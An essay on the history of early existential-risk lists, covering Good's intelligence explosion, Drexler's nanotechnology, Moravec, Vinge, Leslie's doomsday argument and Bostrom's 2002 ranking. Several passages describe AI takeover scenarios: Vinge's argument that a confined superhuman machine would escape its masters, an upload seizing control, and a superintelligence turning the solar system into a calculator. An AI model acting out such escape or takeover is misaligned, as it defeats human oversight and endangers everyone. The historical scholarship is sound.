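# Nanotechnology and superintelligence in early lists of existential risks, 1996 to 2008 and after

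## Molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence before 1996

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Between 1996 and 2008, philosophers and scientists published four lists of such dangers. The philosopher John Leslie wrote the first, *The End of the World* (1996). The philosopher Nick Bostrom followed with the paper "Existential Risks" (2002), and the astronomer Martin Rees with *Our Final Century* (2003). In 2008 Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which also covers disasters humanity would survive.

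All four works discuss molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence beyond the human level, alongside familiar threats such as nuclear war, disease and asteroids. Bostrom, who arranged his risks in rough order of probability, put both technologies above asteroids, even though asteroids have struck the Earth many times and nobody had built a molecular factory or a machine more intelligent than its makers. The authors included both technologies partly because they took the pair from earlier work. Ten years before Leslie's book, the American engineer Eric Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that each technology would hasten the other, and that both threatened life on Earth. Concern about machine intelligence predates Drexler's book.

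### The basic terms

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is more modest and concerns nanoscale materials, such as coatings and powders. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler recalled introducing the word in 1986 for an idea he credited to the physicist Richard Feynman, of tiny machines that make products precise to the atom. A chemist, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains, mixes solutions in a beaker and lets the attractions and repulsions between molecules determine how they combine. Molecular machines would instead put the pieces where the designer wants them. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes molecular-scale gears, shafts and bearings, and compares the whole to an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot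 arms.

The central device in this scheme is the assembler, a molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build other structures. According to the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would use physical force to supply the energy for reactions that would not happen readily by themselves. It could also make copies of itself, and the economics of the proposal depend on this, because a single molecular machine handles too little matter to produce anything of useful size. MIT Technology Review compares this to the potato, which is full of intricate molecular machinery but costs very little because it makes more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. But Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", a line quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

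Self-copying is also the source of the best-known hazard, grey goo, a runaway population of self-replicating nanomachines that consumes the living world. In a 1986 passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the ground with foliage that nothing can eat. Artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The arithmetic of such growth was disputed in the 2000s.

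A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The word need not refer to a computer, but the *Superintelligence FAQ* notes that writers mostly use it for hypothetical future AIs.

A risk taxonomy is a list of risks sorted into classes, with or without a ranking by probability. Sorting the risks commits the author to a view of what causes what. An author can class nanotechnology as an accident risk or as a weapon, and can treat it as a separate danger from AI or as part of the same one, but Drexler's book makes both choices difficult.

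### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing asked what would become of people if machines came to think better than they do. In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought the human species would still "feel greatly humbled".

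I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, mostly about whether engineers should imitate the brain. IBM issued it the following June as a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. In it, Good (1959) reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good wrote that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

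Six years later, Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

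Most of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at design. The explosion also requires that the designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Good called the explosion unquestionable but did not argue for this premise.

Good did answer another objection, from B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world,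 he suggested that such a machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good believed such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he also raised the possibility that it would make the human race redundant. Drexler later described assemblers as a similar source of both hope and threat.

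There is also a hint of the later pairing in Good's remarks on hardware. He expected the machine to need a vast artificial neural network with most of its parts working at once, and he looked forward to great advances in miniaturisation by 1980. He remarked that the machine would not reach the drawing board until others had "built small", conceivably with DNA, but he had no theory of how anyone would do that.

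### Engines of Creation

According to *About the Author*, Drexler's own account, his work on molecular systems began with a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and later included doctoral research at MIT. In between, he published a popular book, *Engines of Creation*. Its chapter "Thinking Machines" is about artificial intelligence, and "Engines of Destruction" is about what assemblers and thinking machines together might do to people.

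In "Thinking Machines", Drexler began by separating social AI, which would converse with and understand people, from technical AI, which would deal with the physical world. Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, concerns the social kind. An automated engineer would not have to pass it, only to propose designs, test them against physical law and keep the good ones. Drexler's favourite early example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb and designed winning fleets for a naval war game. If technical AI is enough for engineering, machines could transform the field well before one could pass for a person.

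Drexler's argument then goes in two directions, starting with the effect of assemblers on AI. A machine that places individual atoms can make computer parts only a few atoms wide, and Drexler sketched a mechanical computer about the size of a bacterium. Such hardware would be fast. Nerve signals are slow, and Drexler estimated that a device organised like a brain but built from molecular electronics could think about a million times faster. Molecular instruments could also trace the structure of a brain in detail, so engineers might be able to reproduce its working parts without first having a theory of thought.

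AI would, in turn, bring assemblers sooner. Much of the difficulty of building a first assembler lies in design, because engineers have to search an enormous number of molecules for ones that fit together into working parts. Software that did some of the search would shorten the job, even if it were not superintelligent. Once assemblers exist, design becomes an even tighter constraint, because an assembler can build a complicated object cheaply, but only after somebody has designed it. An automated engineer that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

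Together, the two halves form a loop in which better computers make better machine engineers, which make better assemblers, which make better computers. This loop adds manufacturing to Good's intelligence explosion. Good's machine could design its successor, but someone still had to find the money and materials to build it, and Good doubted that anyone would put up even a thousandth of a Keynes before seeing a working model. Assemblers that copy themselves would make building the successor nearly as quick and cheap as designing it.

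Drexler's loop shows that each technology would help the other, but not that either needs the other. Computers could become much faster by ordinary means, as they did, and chemists could learn to build molecular machines without clever software. If assemblers proved impossible, one route to fast computers would be lost, but Good's argument would still be a reason to worry. If AI proved impossible, the case for worrying about assemblers would be only somewhat weaker, since a self-copying machine can be dangerous without being intelligent. The link matters most for timing, because a breakthrough in one field could set off a breakthrough in the other, and people may then have to face both at once.

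"Engines of Destruction" examines how assemblers and AI could give one state power over others. In an ordinary arms race, a country has to build factories before it can produce weapons in quantity, and its rivals can watch the factories being built. Assemblers would remove most of that delay because they could build the factories too, and AI would speed up weapons design. Drexler concluded that the first state to make the assembler breakthrough could rapidly build a decisive military force, and that advanced AI could confer a comparable advantage. A state with intelligent machines and assemblers could also use them to occupy and administer territory, which it could not do with nuclear bombs.

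A state with nanotechnology could also do without its people, whom rulers have always needed to grow food, pay taxes and fight. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) repeated Drexler's point dryly, writing that given all that nanotechnology can do, perhaps governments would simply decide "that they no longer need citizens".

This danger has almost nothing in common with grey goo, and Drexler distinguished the two. Grey goo would be an accident, caused by an escaped replicator or a failed control system. Drexler treated accidents as an engineering problem. He proposed that researchers confine their experiments to tiny sealed laboratories, that manufacturers use limited assemblers, which cannot copy themselves, and that designers build critical systems with redundant parts so that one fault does not make the whole system fail.

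These safeguards don't help against deliberate abuse, since a government that wants a weapon will leave them out. Drexler's answers to that problem were political and military. He doubted that a ban would work, because a country that stopped its own research would give the lead to another. He preferred that democracies reach the technology first, cooperate in developing it, and prepare what he called active shields, automated defences that would destroy hostile replicators much as an immune system destroys microbes. This half of the chapter is less convincing, because such a shield would itself be a formidable weapon, and Drexler's plan relies on whoever builds it first not to misuse it.

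The distinction mattered more to Drexler than to many of his readers, who remembered grey goo. Years later he called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" but still insisted that advanced nanotechnologies raise serious concerns.

Some readers did not see the book as engineering. A critique in the Whole Earth Review (1990) described it as reading like a manifesto and referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology". The same article traces that following to a small Nanotechnology Study Group, whose members had discussed what would happen if nanorobots got out of control. The sceptics had a point about the evidence, since Drexler had no working device, only arguments from physics about what might be possible. His case for either danger could be no better than those arguments.

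### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, foresaw a similar future through his work in robotics. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, a scenario that Kirkus Reviews singled out. He based the forecast on a trend in hardware. Leithauser (1989) reported in the *New Yorker* review *No Loyalty to DNA* that Moravec estimated the amount of computation a dollar buys had grown a trillionfold since the beginning of the century, and that the largest supercomputers of the day matched the one-gram brain of a mouse.

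Moravec's argument about what happens next is evolutionary. Humans inherit culture as well as genes, and they store more and more of that culture outside their bodies, in books and above all in computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines take over a little more of that work every year, and eventually they will be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Moravec called this the completion of a genetic takeover. Human DNA is then "out of a job", and culture passes directly from one generation of machines to the next.

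Good had left open whether people would survive their last invention. Moravec cheerfully described a world in which the human race "has been swept away". He regarded the machines as humanity's offspring, and expected that people could join them by transferring their minds into computers. Platt's 1995 profile of him, *Superhumanism*, presented him as unworried by his own prediction that robots would be as smart as people by 2040 and would then displace them as the dominant form of life. Leithauser was less comfortable, observing that in Moravec's future the individual might live for ever while the species as anyone has known it would vanish. He also complained that Moravec assumed a machine could duplicate a mind, when people in the field were arguing about whether it could.

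Whether *Mind Children* describes a catastrophe therefore depends on what one wants to preserve, which no forecast about robots can settle. A reader who cares about intelligence and culture may see a succession, while one who cares about human beings will see an extinction. Molecular machinery also has a minor role in the book. Leithauser's list of Moravec's inventions includes "protein robots" small enough to assemble machinery molecule by molecule.

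Vinge combined these ideas in a short 1993 article, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created, probably between 2005 and 2030, and called the resulting upheaval "the Singularity". Vinge quoted Good's argument, including the forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He complained that Good had not pursued the argument's most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to the 1965 passage he quoted, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959.

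Vinge had a more practical disagreement with Drexler, who agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming but held that people could confine such machines, inspect their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out, given years of their own time. This is a good argument against holding long conversations with a confined machine, but a weaker one against asking it for one design at a time and checking each. Vinge also thought that building strict rules into the machine would fail, because the rules would make it less able than unrestricted competitors, which people would prefer.

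Like Drexler, Vinge expected prohibition to fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. If people could neither prevent nor confine machine intelligence, he thought the physical extinction of the human race was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Three years later, Leslie drew on both Drexler and Moravec for the first of the four lists.

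## John Leslie's list of 1996

Leslie's *The End of the World* lists dangers and argues that people underestimate all of them. Leslie taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada and had written a good deal about cosmology, which is where the argument came from. Two chapters describe the dangers, a third discusses how to judge them, and a fourth asks why anyone should want to prolong human history. Two more cover the doomsday argument, which uses probability to conclude that humanity is more likely to die out soon than the ordinary evidence suggests. John Allemang, who reviewed the book in *Quill and Quire*, thought this argument took up disproportionate space and found Leslie most accessible when he simply surveyed the risks.

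### The list

Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, copied out Leslie's list in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). The list has twenty-three numbered dangers, followed by a looser group of risks from philosophy.

| Class | Dangers, in Leslie's order |
|---|---|
| Risks already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological warfare; chemical warfare; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse effect; pollution; disease |
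| Often unrecognised: natural disasters | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other astronomical explosions; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Often unrecognised: man-made disasters | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; some other technology that had become vital to survival; a new big bang in the laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
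| Risks from philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauerian pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Nanotechnology is third among the man-made disasters on Leslie's list, and computers are fourth. Genetic engineering is second, and the fifth entry covers any other technology, perhaps an agricultural one, that people had come to depend on for survival.

Leslie divided dangers mainly by how well known they were. He put nuclear war and nanotechnology in different classes, although both are man-made, because everybody had heard of nuclear war. A danger's class therefore reflects how much attention it got in the mid-1990s, and has little to do with how it would kill people or how likely it is to do so.

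The numbering in Leslie's list is not a ranking. Unwillingness to rear children comes first in the man-made group, ahead of every technology, and nanotechnology comes before computers, though Leslie elsewhere treated computers as the more pressing threat. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, called the book "a bit of a mess" and complained that Leslie piled up the scenarios without much attention to order or plausibility.

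Leslie included the philosophical risks because humanity's survival may at some point depend on a decision, such as whether to answer a nuclear strike or how much to spend on limiting global warming, and people who see nothing wrong with extinction may decide badly. Negative utilitarians, for example, believe that ethics should aim only at reducing suffering, so a consistent one might prefer an empty world, which contains no suffering. The prisoner's dilemma is a different kind of risk. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated.

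### Grey goo, computers and replacement

Leslie (1996) summarised his case for newspaper readers in *The end is nigh*, published a month before the book. He moved from genetic engineering to nanotechnology by comparing two disasters. An ingeniously modified organism might reproduce so well that it choked out everything else, which he called a "green scum disaster". Grey goo would be much the same, with machines in place of organisms.

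Leslie thought nanotechnology was probably still two or three centuries away. Perhaps for that reason, the article doesn't discuss safeguards like Drexler's. It covers only accidents with nanotechnology and leaves out deliberate abuse by governments, which had worried Drexler more.

Leslie linked the two technologies through hardware. He explained that nanomachines could copy themselves because they would carry highly miniaturised computers, then remarked that the main threat in the near future came from full-sized computers. This connection is much weaker than Drexler's loop, because a reader of Leslie could worry about either technology without worrying about the other.

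As early as 1996, Leslie placed computers ahead of nanotechnology, at least in time. Two of his reasons, however, did not depend on very intelligent machines. He wrote that computers control nuclear weapons to a degree that governments keep secret, and that they run increasingly important information systems, which might break down catastrophically. Allemang praised the book's detailed material on false alarms in military detection systems, and such alarms are faults in fairly unintelligent machines. It is also hard to see how the failure of an information system could kill everyone, unless it started a war or people could no longer feed themselves without the system.

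Leslie's remaining worry about computers is closer to those of Good and Vinge. People working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and several suggested that it might be good if computers then replaced every human being, since the computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. Moravec had written cheerfully about such a replacement. Leslie wrote that at least one expert had announced he was working towards it, and that the computers might soon be working towards it themselves.

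That last remark is the closest the article comes to discussing machines that escape human control. Elsewhere, the danger is that people will deliberately hand the world over to machines because they believe the machines deserve it more. A better off-switch would not remove that danger, so Leslie argued against the belief.

The case for replacement assumes that the machines would have better lives than people do. Leslie objected that only a conscious being can have a life worth living, and he thought it far from clear that computers would ever be conscious, however smart they became. A civilisation of unconscious machines might prove theorems and build cities for millions of years with nobody there to enjoy any of it, and Leslie would count that as extinction in the full sense.

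The objection would be much weaker if the machines were conscious and really were happier. One could still object to what happened to the humans, but could no longer say that everything of value was gone. Leslie did not claim to know that machines can't be conscious. Doubt was enough for his argument, because if the enthusiasts were wrong, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

He also disagreed with philosophers who saw no tragedy in an empty world. Many of them treated ethics as a way of reducing conflict between people and held that merely possible people have no right to be born. On that view, a generation that let the human race die out without hurting anyone alive would have wronged nobody. Leslie thought the loss of all those future lives was a great evil. Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the main thrust of the book but noted that Leslie had neglected the repugnant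 conclusion. This is a well-known difficulty for anyone who counts extra lives as a gain, because a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would then be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

Neither nanotechnology nor AI stood out to the book's reviewers. Allemang mentioned nanotechnology disasters in passing, as an example of Leslie's range. Reilly found the possible collapse of the vacuum of space the most intriguing of the technological dangers, though he thought it fanciful. Bracewell reproduced the whole list but wrote that the risk to focus on was population growth. None of them discussed the replacement of people by machines.

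### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie took it up and became its most persistent defender. Another astrophysicist, Richard Gott, arrived at a version independently.

One of Leslie's lottery examples, which Reilly repeats, shows how the reasoning works. Suppose you have entered a lottery and think it 98% likely that there are 1,000 tickets in the urn and 2% likely that there are only 10. Your ticket then comes out among the first three. The chance of that is 30% with 10 tickets and 0.3% with 1,000, a hundredfold difference. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence, you should therefore multiply the odds that there are only 10 tickets by a hundred. They go from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of about 67%.

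Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* replaces the tickets with people and compares two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live. Under Doom Soon, humanity dies out within a century or so and the total is 200 billion. Under Doom Delayed, people colonise the galaxy and the total is 200 trillion. After considering nuclear weapons, asteroids, nanotechnology and other risks, you might put the probability of Doom Soon at 5%. You then take into account your birth rank, which is your position in the order of all human births, about 60 billion.

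If you are equally likely to have any position in the sequence, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion under Doom Soon and 1 in 200 trillion under Doom Delayed. Bayes's theorem gives:

P(Doom Soon | rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The risk has risen from 5% to 98% without any new information about bombs or nanomachines. The increase comes entirely from the ratio between the two totals, which is a thousand to one. The exact rank does not matter, as long as it is possible under both hypotheses.

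The calculation depends on treating yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom named this premise the self-sampling assumption, and it is reasonable in simple cases. If a hundred people each wake up in a closed cubicle, and ninety of the cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red, each person should be 90% confident of being in a blue one. If they all bet on blue, ninety will win.

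An obvious objection is that a Roman could have argued the same way and been wrong. Leslie replied that the Roman would have reasoned correctly from what he knew. The Roman was in an improbable position, since few people had lived by then compared with the number still to come, and good reasoning about probabilities leads the few people in such positions to wrong conclusions. The reply is fair, because someone who bets that he won't win the lottery has not reasoned badly if he then wins.

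The philosopher Mark Greenberg raised a more damaging objection in *Apocalypse not just now*, published in the London Review of Books. He argued that we are simply the people who happen to be here when the question comes up, not a random draw from the human race, and that treating whoever is at hand as a random sample is a common statistical error.

Greenberg then supposed, for the sake of argument, that you could have been born at any point in history. The urn examples also assume that your ticket would have been in the urn even if the urn were small. Suppose instead that an urn holds either all the balls from 1 to 100 or just ten of them, chosen at random, and you draw ball 3. With the full urn, the chance of that was 1 in 100. With ten balls, there was a 1 in 10 chance that ball 3 was in the urn and a 1 in 10 chance of drawing it if it was, which again makes 1 in 100, so the draw is no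 evidence for either hypothesis. Similarly, if you might have been any of the trillions of people in a long history, then in a short history you would probably never have been born, and your existence is no evidence for the short one.

Leslie answered that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. He found it counterintuitive that a person's chance of being born should rise with the number of humans. In a public exchange with Greenberg, he fell back on the claim that a vast future population would make us "exceptionally early", even if we could not have been born later. Greenberg thought this begged the question. If you had no chance of being born at another time, then saying you are unlikely to be early just means that a large future population is unlikely, which is what Leslie had set out to prove.

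The doomsday argument depends on whether your existence counts as evidence that many people exist. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) had already shown that if it does, the risk returns to 5%. A history with a thousand times as many people gives you a thousand times as many chances to appear in it, which exactly cancels the factor of a thousand. Bostrom, in his notes to the *Preprint archive*, calls this premise the self-indication assumption and objects that its supporters have not dealt with its consequences. It would allow a philosopher who had made no observations to be almost certain that the universe is enormously populous, merely because such a universe has more people in it. Bostrom defended the doomsday argument against several attempted refutations but concluded that it is not valid as it stands.

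Greenberg's objection shows that the doomsday argument needs a premise that Leslie did not establish, but not that the premise is false. In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, Sober (2003) criticized the same weakness on different grounds, pointing out that assumptions about how a sample was drawn have testable consequences, whereas the doomsday argument is supposed to work without empirical investigation.

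Leslie's question about conscious machines also affects who is counted in the argument. Bostrom's primer notes that if humans soon develop into something far more advanced, it is unclear whether those successors belong in the same group as us for the purposes of the argument. Suppose machines replace people and fill the galaxy. If they are conscious and belong in the group, this is a version of Doom Delayed, and the argument weighs against it as heavily as against a galaxy full of humans. If they are not conscious, the last observer died with the last human, and the argument makes that outcome more probable. Anyone who accepts the reasoning should therefore fear replacement by unconscious machines more than replacement by conscious ones.

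### The estimate of 30 per cent

Leslie gave two different figures within about a month. In his article, he wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument. His book is a little more hopeful. In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, he was inclined to call the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bostrom (2009) restated this as a 30% chance of failing to survive, based partly on the doomsday argument. The number became well known in that form, and the computer scientist Bill Joy repeated it in 2000.

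Neither figure comes from a calculation like the one above. Moving from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds of extinction by about thirteen, and moving from 5% to 30% by about eight, whereas a comparison between 200 billion and 200 trillion people would have multiplied them by a thousand. Leslie applied his argument in a much weaker form because he thought the world was probably not deterministic. The lottery examples assume that the number of tickets in the urn is already fixed. If the number of future humans depends on events that could still go either way, there is no definite total for a birth rank to be evidence about. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) still held that the weakened argument should make people more reluctant to expect a very long future, but he allowed that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. He did not say how much indeterminism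 weakens the argument, so the choice between 30% and 40% was a matter of judgement.

Leslie's 30% cannot be divided between nanotechnology and computers, because he did not estimate each danger and combine the results. His stated reason for not doing so was that the total risk cannot exceed 100%. Bracewell was rightly unimpressed, because standard methods of combining risks never produce a total above 100%. If twenty independent dangers each had a 2% chance of ending humanity over five centuries, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%, close to the 70% implied by Leslie's figure. But the method needs a probability for each danger, and nobody had a defensible one for grey goo or for replacement by machines.

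The doomsday argument raises the odds of an early end from whatever cause, treating a plague and a swarm of nanomachines almost alike, so it can't supply those numbers. (A danger that struck in fifty years would get a slightly bigger boost than one that struck in three hundred, since fewer people would have been born in the meantime.) Reilly saw that the argument can make a speculative risk, which one might have dismissed at 1% or 2%, large enough to worry about. But this holds only if the original estimate was reasonable. If self-copying nanomachines are physically impossible, their probability is zero and the argument can't raise it.

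The entries also overlap. A nuclear war started by a faulty computer would belong under both nuclear war and computers, and a replicator that multiplied out of control because of an error in its on-board computer could go under computers or nanotechnology. Part of the 30% must also go to the two entries Leslie labelled "something-we-know-not-what".

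## Nick Bostrom's ranking of 2002

In April 2001 Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, gave a talk on human extinction at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology. Soon afterwards he offered its members a longer version and, according to Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, wondered whether it might become one of the institute's white papers. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002. His first audience took assemblers more seriously than most scientists did, which is relevant to what he put at the top of his list.

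In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) grouped dangers by what they would do to humanity's future, whereas Leslie had grouped them mainly by how well known they were. Within each group, Bostrom listed the dangers in rough order of probability.

### The definition

Bostrom first classified risks of every size by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). This produced six kinds of risk, each with an example.

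| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it. A terminal disaster kills its victims or harms them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for, as a life sentence in prison would do to a single person. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

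The definition excludes even terrible events from which humanity as a whole could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Leslie had listed the loss of the ozone layer among the threats to human survival, but Bostrom treated a thinning ozone layer as the standard example of a global problem that people could endure.

On the other hand, the definition includes some futures in which nobody dies. Bostrom thought that people might one day become "posthuman", with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical abilities, and that if humanity never did, it would have lost most of its potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable human life, without major technological progress, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Few people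 would regard the two as comparable. The objection doesn't apply to the disasters that kill everyone, but it affects how much one should worry about the rest of the list.

A danger can also qualify as an existential risk even if it is physically impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people involved feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This could not have happened, but Bostrom counted it as an existential risk at the time of the test because nobody yet knew it was impossible. By the same standard, grey goo belonged on a 2002 list even if chemists later proved that such machines could not work.

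### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, borrowing two of the names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth. One example is an asteroid impact that kills everyone.

In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman. For example, a religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to make its rule permanent. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

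A shriek is a future in which posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's leading example is an upload, a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. Such a mind would be easy to improve by running it faster or giving it more hardware. Beyond some point it might work out how to improve itself, which would set off Good's intelligence explosion. If this happened quickly, one former human being could become vastly more intelligent than everybody else, stop anyone else from uploading, and arrange the future to suit itself.

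In a whimper, posthuman civilisation flourishes at first but gradually loses the things people value. Bostrom worried most about evolution among minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spent time and resources on play or other "hobbies" would lose ground to those that did nothing but compete, and the winners might not be conscious. Leslie had feared that people would hand the world to unconscious machines out of misplaced generosity, but in Bostrom's scenario competition could produce the same result without anyone choosing it. The only remedy Bostrom could see was a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top level of organisation with the power to change the terms of competition. He suggested that this could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

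### The eleven bangs

Bostrom ranked eleven bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction.

| Rank | Danger | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Somebody releases destructive replicators, or states armed with nanotechnology go to war |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | An all-out war kills everyone, or survivors die out after civilisation collapses |
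| 3 | Simulation shutdown | The world is a computer simulation and somebody turns it off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers give it the wrong goals by mistake |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A tyrant, terrorist or lunatic makes a doomsday virus |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | Replicators escape or malfunction |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | |
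| 8 | Physics disasters | A particle accelerator sets off an unknown and destructive process |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A pandemic spreads through modern travel and crowded cities |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The object would probably have to be more than a kilometre across |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming feeds on itself, as it may have done on Venus |

Bostrom wrote that he meant the order "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions". He ranked an unforeseen cause seventh, judging it more likely to wipe out humanity than natural disease, asteroids or runaway warming. He left out supernovae, supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of fertility because he thought them too improbable.

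Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology first because he thought somebody who wanted to destroy the world could release self-copying robots to eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sun. He also thought that designing such a robot would be considerably easier than designing a defence against it. He offered little argument for this, but if he was right, the weapon would exist before the defence did, and governments would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands until the defence was ready. They limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by watching for rare isotopes and large factories, but a nanotechnology programme might need neither.

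A defence that stopped terrorists would still leave the danger of war between states. Bostrom relied on an argument by Mark Gubrud that molecular manufacturing would destabilise the world. Rivals would have overwhelming reasons to build more weapons, leading to a runaway arms race, and to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom added that the nuclear arms race had happened even though people predicted it.

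Bostrom ranked accidents five places lower because engineers could do much to prevent them. Besides taking precautions like Drexler's, they could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He conceded that armies might not take such care, and drew a comparison with nuclear engineering, which can be peaceful in principle but in practice led to large arsenals on hair-trigger alert and a standing risk of accidental war.

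The ranking of misuse above accident is the best-supported comparison on the list. Both dangers require much the same machines, so doubt about whether anyone can build them lowers the probability of both, and their order depends mainly on how people would behave. Ranking misuse above nuclear war is harder to justify. Comparing them requires multiplying the probabilities that the weapon will exist, that somebody will use it, and that everyone will then die. Nuclear weapons already existed, but Bostrom doubted whether even an all-out war would kill everybody. It was easier to imagine replicators killing everyone than to imagine anyone building them.

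Whether nanotechnology ranks above nuclear war can depend on how likely the technology is to be developed, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose there is a 20% chance of all-out nuclear war and a 10% chance that such a war would end humanity, for a total risk of 2%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that somebody will develop destructive replicators, a 10% chance that somebody will then release them, and a 90% chance that a release would be fatal. The total risk from replicators is then 4.5%, which puts nanotechnology first. If the chance of developing replicators is only 10%, their total risk falls to 0.9% and nuclear war ranks higher. Bostrom didn't estimate how likely the technology was, so a reader can't tell how much scepticism about it would change his order.

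Bostrom gave superintelligence one short paragraph. He wrote that its makers might give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intelligence gave it the power to do so. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The mistake is to turn a subgoal into a supergoal. Computing power was meant as a means to something people wanted, but the machine pursues it at the expense of everything else.

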